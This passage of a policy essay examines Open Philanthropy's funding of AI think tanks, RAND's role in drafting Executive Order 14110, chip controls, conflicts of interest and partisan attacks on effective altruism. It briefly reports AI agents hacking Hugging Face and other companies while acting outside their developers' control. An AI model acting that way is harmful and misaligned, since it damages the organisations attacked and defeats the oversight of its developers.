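Open Philanthropy made its first large AI gift to RAND that same month. Hiday said the money did not influence RAND's recommendations, and the timing partly supports this. Alstott had already shown a detailed plan to dozens of staffers, so he had probably written most of it before the gift could have funded much of the work. Alstott also belonged to Matheny's circle well before that. Khan had thanked him for comments on the 2019 chip paper.

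Matheny also supported licensing, in testimony to Congress and in the Washington Post. On the day of Alstott's email, he told a Senate subcommittee that he worried about dangerous models that others stole from the United States or built with American chips (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose AI work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, later advocated licensing too.

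In December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's role in the order itself. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the main points in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had said days before the signing that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and in 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

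RAND contributed in all of these accounts, but they differ on how much. They can all be true, since Alstott's team could have written drafts without Matheny, and the White House could have treated long drafts as recommendations. Only the drafts would show how much of RAND's wording was kept.

Cruz went further and claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. He was referring to Alstott's (2023) testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, given six weeks before the order was signed. A comparison of the testimony with section 4 does not support his claim.

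| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Large clusters must be reported, be secure and check who is running very large computations | Required reports on clusters; proposed customer checks only for foreign users of American cloud services |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Required developers to report their protections, with the same threshold |
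| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training; unsafe models could be held back | Required reports of red-team results; no mandatory independent assessment and no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour for companies and agencies to share safety problems | Nothing |
| Gene synthesis companies must check their customers | Encouraged screening of customers, and tied federal research funding to it |
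| Synthesised genetic material above a set length must be screened | Encouraged screening of orders, and tied federal research funding to it |

The White House took up five of Alstott's six recommendations in some form, usually a weaker one. It turned several of his mandatory safeguards into reports or incentives, and it dropped the part of his third recommendation closest to licensing, the possibility of holding back an unsafe model.

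The best textual evidence for RAND's influence on the order is the figure of 10^26, which Alstott had suggested in September as a possible threshold for security rules. He described it as several times more computation than any earlier model had used, so few if any existing models would have reached it. But RAND staff were in touch with the White House while it was preparing the order, and the number could have originated with either of them or with someone else.

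The evidence linking grantee to rule is stronger here than in the chip case, because RAND admits that it advised on the text. Open Philanthropy's own link to the rule is weaker, because although it funded RAND's AI work, there is no evidence that it asked for the reporting requirement or saw the drafts.

Judging by the purposes and dates of their grants, Carnegie, the Institute for Progress and IAPS can claim less credit for either measure.

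### What became of the rules

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, fifteen months after Biden signed it. An order he signed in June 2026 still addresses security but relies on voluntary cooperation. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that companies can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats.

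The chip controls proved more durable, though they did not work as intended at first. Nvidia kept selling China slightly slower chips, which the Bureau judged to be nearly as good for training AI models. The Commerce Department widened the rules in October 2023 to cover many more chips and issued further large updates in December 2024 and January 2025, according to CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank. Experts at CNAS (2023) noted that the October 2023 update left cloud computing unresolved. Khan had pointed out in 2021 that a Chinese buyer could rent restricted chips through the cloud without importing any.

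In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the January 2025 rule that would have extended chip licensing far beyond China. The Examiner's article says only that the administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", directly after discussing Buchanan's role in the controls on China. Readers could easily mistake this for the October 2022 rules, which were a separate measure.

Muehlhauser has argued that most concrete progress against the worst AI risks came from dozens of people who worked for years, largely out of public view, and he gave the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as one arguable example. He has an interest in this view because he funded some of those people, and work done in private leaves few records to check. His account does fit the careers of Khan, Matheny and Buchanan, who studied these subjects at CSET before they went into government. As an account of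 philanthropy's influence, it fits Sullivan, Estevez and Krueger less well, because their authority to make or coordinate policy did not come from a grant. Calling the controls progress is also debatable, because the best-known part of the 2022 rules, the restriction on chip sales to every Chinese buyer, went against the published advice of the researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had paid for.

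## The dispute over philanthropic influence

In October 2023, shortly before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a long investigation of Open Philanthropy's spending there. It opened with a programme that paid people to work inside the government, and also covered the grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS.

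The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and funds their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. By the time of the article, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's closest allies on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed licensing for advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

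The fellows' effect on legislation is unclear. Young's office said that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September show at least two fellows in the room. The fellows were close to the people writing AI bills, but none of the offices credited a fellow with a particular provision.

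Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy of distracting Congress from present harms, serving AI companies, hiding its role and helping one political party.

### Distant risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would distract lawmakers from harms AI systems were already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and weaker privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress had so little time for technology that it might get only one chance to pass a law. He did not want lawmakers to use that chance on catastrophes whose likelihood nobody had established.

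RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks while they study other effects of AI. Tessa Baker of CSET said that some of its researchers emphasised real-world harms. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. These are good answers about research, since a think tank with more money can study more subjects, but they don't really answer Venkatasubramanian, because grants don't increase the time Congress has.

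Some evidence suggests that concern about catastrophic AI risks did not crowd out concern about AI ethics. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe the AI ethics movement, which works on issues such as bias and transparency, as unusually successful in getting policymakers' attention. They also think the two communities share some goals, including privacy and independent auditing. Executive Order 14110 had whole sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, although RAND staff who worried about catastrophic risks helped draft its security provisions. The effect on Congress is harder to judge because we don't know what bills members might have written if they had spent their time differently.

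Venkatasubramanian's question about evidence is also easier to answer than it was in 2023. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped start, to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, told Smith that its early bets on AI safety now looked "quite prescient". Hacking a website is far less serious than causing human extinction, but AI systems acting outside their developers' control are now a present harm, so the line between present harms and extinction risk is less clear than the critics assumed.

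### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Several people who gave or received Open Philanthropy's money have also had ties to leading AI companies.

| Person | Role at the funder or a grantee | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main donor, with Cari Tuna | Took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Former chief executive of Open Philanthropy | On OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021; married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei |
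| Luke Muehlhauser | Led grants on AI governance | On Anthropic's board in 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | President of RAND | Anthropic trustee from September to December 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of CNAS | Anthropic trustee from June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment when appointed | Anthropic trustee from January 2026 |

Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz also had older links to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year.

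The trustees belong to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) repeated that new trustees have no financial stake. Matheny stepped down after about three months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Fontaine's appointment, which the Trust announced on Anthropic's website, came after the period of the grants discussed here. The trustees therefore did not stand to profit, but the heads of three of the six think tanks have helped to oversee one AI company.

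Moskovitz had a financial stake in Anthropic. He told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would go "back into our philanthropic work". *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that he and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle by November 2025. Levine said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided".

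The dates partly support him. Open Philanthropy recommended CSET's launch grant in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and had funded AI safety since before OpenAI existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A wish to enrich Anthropic therefore can't explain how the programme began. But about 60% of the AI money for the six think tanks dates from 2021 or later, so the investment could in principle have influenced most of it.

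The policies that grantees supported are a better test, and the dispute over them is mostly about licensing. Raji argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the existing leaders. Levine argued that rules for the most capable models would instead burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose less dangerous systems would not need a licence.

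Raji and Levine could both be right, because they have different competitors in mind. A small company that stays below the licensing threshold pays nothing, which helps it compete with the leaders. A company that wants to catch up with them has to cross the threshold, and the cost then takes a larger share of its budget than of theirs. A $10 million licence, for example, would take 1% of a $1 billion budget but 10% of a $100 million one. Raji's concern is therefore more important for competition at the frontier, and Levine's reply doesn't address it.

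That still doesn't show that the grantees were working for the companies. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny, who was an Anthropic trustee for part of that year, recommended licensing to Congress in 2023, which put him at odds with one of the company's founders.

In 2024 Karnofsky dealt with the appearance of a conflict by moving from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie as a visiting scholar. He explained that he no longer did much grantmaking, and that confusion about this was a problem because funders have power over the people around them. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its decisions were clearer, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. The separation was only partial, because he planned to stay on Open Philanthropy's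 board, at least for a while, and Carnegie was one of its grantees. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him by February 2025.

In 2026 the worry about money has shifted to the public share sales that Anthropic and OpenAI plan. Berger expects donors enriched by the sales to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on how highly investors value those companies. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moving Moskovitz's stake to a nonprofit doesn't remove this dependence, since charities that criticise Anthropic could still have more to spend if it prospers. The problem is serious for the coming years, but it can't have shaped grants made between 2018 and 2024 unless someone at the funder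 already expected the stake to become a major source of money.

### Disclosure and independence

Other critics objected to the arrangement itself, whatever the donors' motives. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He thought they also should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects from which their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its connection to the fellows. He compared this to a hypothetical pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

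Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Levine said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot said he would prefer the government to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

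An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates the denials. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This probably encouraged sympathetic people to apply, though it was not a test of belief. An Open Philanthropy web page also described "drafting legislation" as part of the fellows' work, which Stretton thought they should not do.

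The think tanks cited their own rules. Hiday said RAND has strict guidelines that stop any funder from influencing its analysis or results. Baker said CSET keeps full discretion over its projects and recommendations. Alexa Whaley, the spokeswoman for CNAS, said it takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts money only for purposes that fit its mission.

These rules leave gaps. Jeff Alstott's licensing plan was not a RAND report, so a rule about RAND's analysis may not have applied to it. CNAS can avoid taking a position while Paul Scharre argues for licensing under his own name. A rule against interfering with research also does not prevent a donor from choosing researchers who already share its views. Raji described the network as "so homogenous in their ideology", and Campos and Schiff mention a similar criticism, that the AI safety field is close to a monoculture. However, Politico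 did not report any case in which Open Philanthropy had changed a grantee's findings.

Venkatasubramanian said the whole arrangement was "kind of hidden", but this is mostly wrong for the think tanks, because Open Philanthropy published its main grants and CSET publishes a list of donors. Horizon was less open. It named its fellows on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. A senator who took advice from a fellow might have had to research who was paying for it.

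### The charge of partisan capture

Senator Ted Cruz made a political version of the complaint in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He argued that the Biden administration was using AI safety to control speech, as he believed it had done on social media. He cited RAND's research on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, and said RAND's help with Executive Order 14110 was unsurprising given RAND's ties to companies that would benefit from it. He asked for documents and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order.

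Cruz made two mistakes about those ties. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook. He also described Matheny as a current Anthropic trustee nine months after Matheny stepped down. He had better evidence for some smaller points, such as Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and the seat on OpenAI's board that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, held until November 2023.

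The network was also less partisan than he implied. Rounds and Young, who both had Horizon fellows, are Republicans, as is Hawley, who co-sponsored the licensing framework. Alstott had sent his plan to staffers from both parties. After hearing testimony from Alstott and others, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

The donors did have political limits. Muehlhauser acknowledged in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said his team had looked for such projects for years and recommended them to other donors, and that there was a shortage of promising proposals, not money. An outside critic replied that the refusal discouraged people from starting groups that would work with the right, so the largest funder's known reluctance may partly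 explain the shortage. Good Ventures' position is better evidence of a political slant than anything in Cruz's letter, although it concerns advocacy and is weak evidence about research at RAND or CSET.

By September 2026 the Trump administration had turned against effective altruism as a whole. This movement, whose supporters try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, has influenced Open Philanthropy from the start. The attacks followed calls from several AI executives to slow development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks placed groups linked to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe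 philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

Some of the criticism concerned the funder directly. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported accusations that Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats, was behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar claim about Anthropic's allies. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser circulating in the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement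 had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed the Amodeis among the people who built its network.

Anthropic's leaders have denied belonging to the movement. Shortly before the September attacks, Berger told Smith that the label had "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff came from elsewhere, but he still agreed with the movement's basic goal and said his organisation funded much of its infrastructure. Who belongs to the movement matters less than whether the warnings are true. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for a slowdown after AI agents hacked outside companies, so concern about AI was not confined to people whom Moskovitz had funded. The campaign did not seem to calm the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

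The administration has meanwhile taken up some of the same work. In October 2026, Emil Michael, the defence official who had called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian", was assigned to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Muehlhauser had listed incident reporting among his policy ideas three years earlier.

### Schmidt's network and the super PACs

Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes how Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence while holding investments in AI companies, including a defence contractor. The commission refused to open its meetings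 and records until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to.

The two networks used similar methods and overlapped, since Matheny sat on Schmidt's commission. But Schmidt had a much more direct conflict of interest. He led an official body that advised the government to spend more on AI while he owned stakes in companies that could sell AI to it. Moskovitz worked through grantees and had promised to give away his returns from Anthropic. EPIC, which wants stronger privacy rules, criticised the commission for favouring AI development over the protection of individuals, so its complaint about Schmidt's influence was partly a complaint about his policies. Many critics' complaints about Open Philanthropy's influence were also partly complaints about its policies.

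AI companies and investors have since begun to spend heavily on elections, partly through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes much AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than the $141 million that Open Philanthropy awarded the six think tanks for AI work in seven years. Some of the industry money came from Anthropic, which funded a rival group that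 supports AI safety.

The industry did not necessarily buy more influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Even a victory could gain the industry little. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation who was running for Congress in New York. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.
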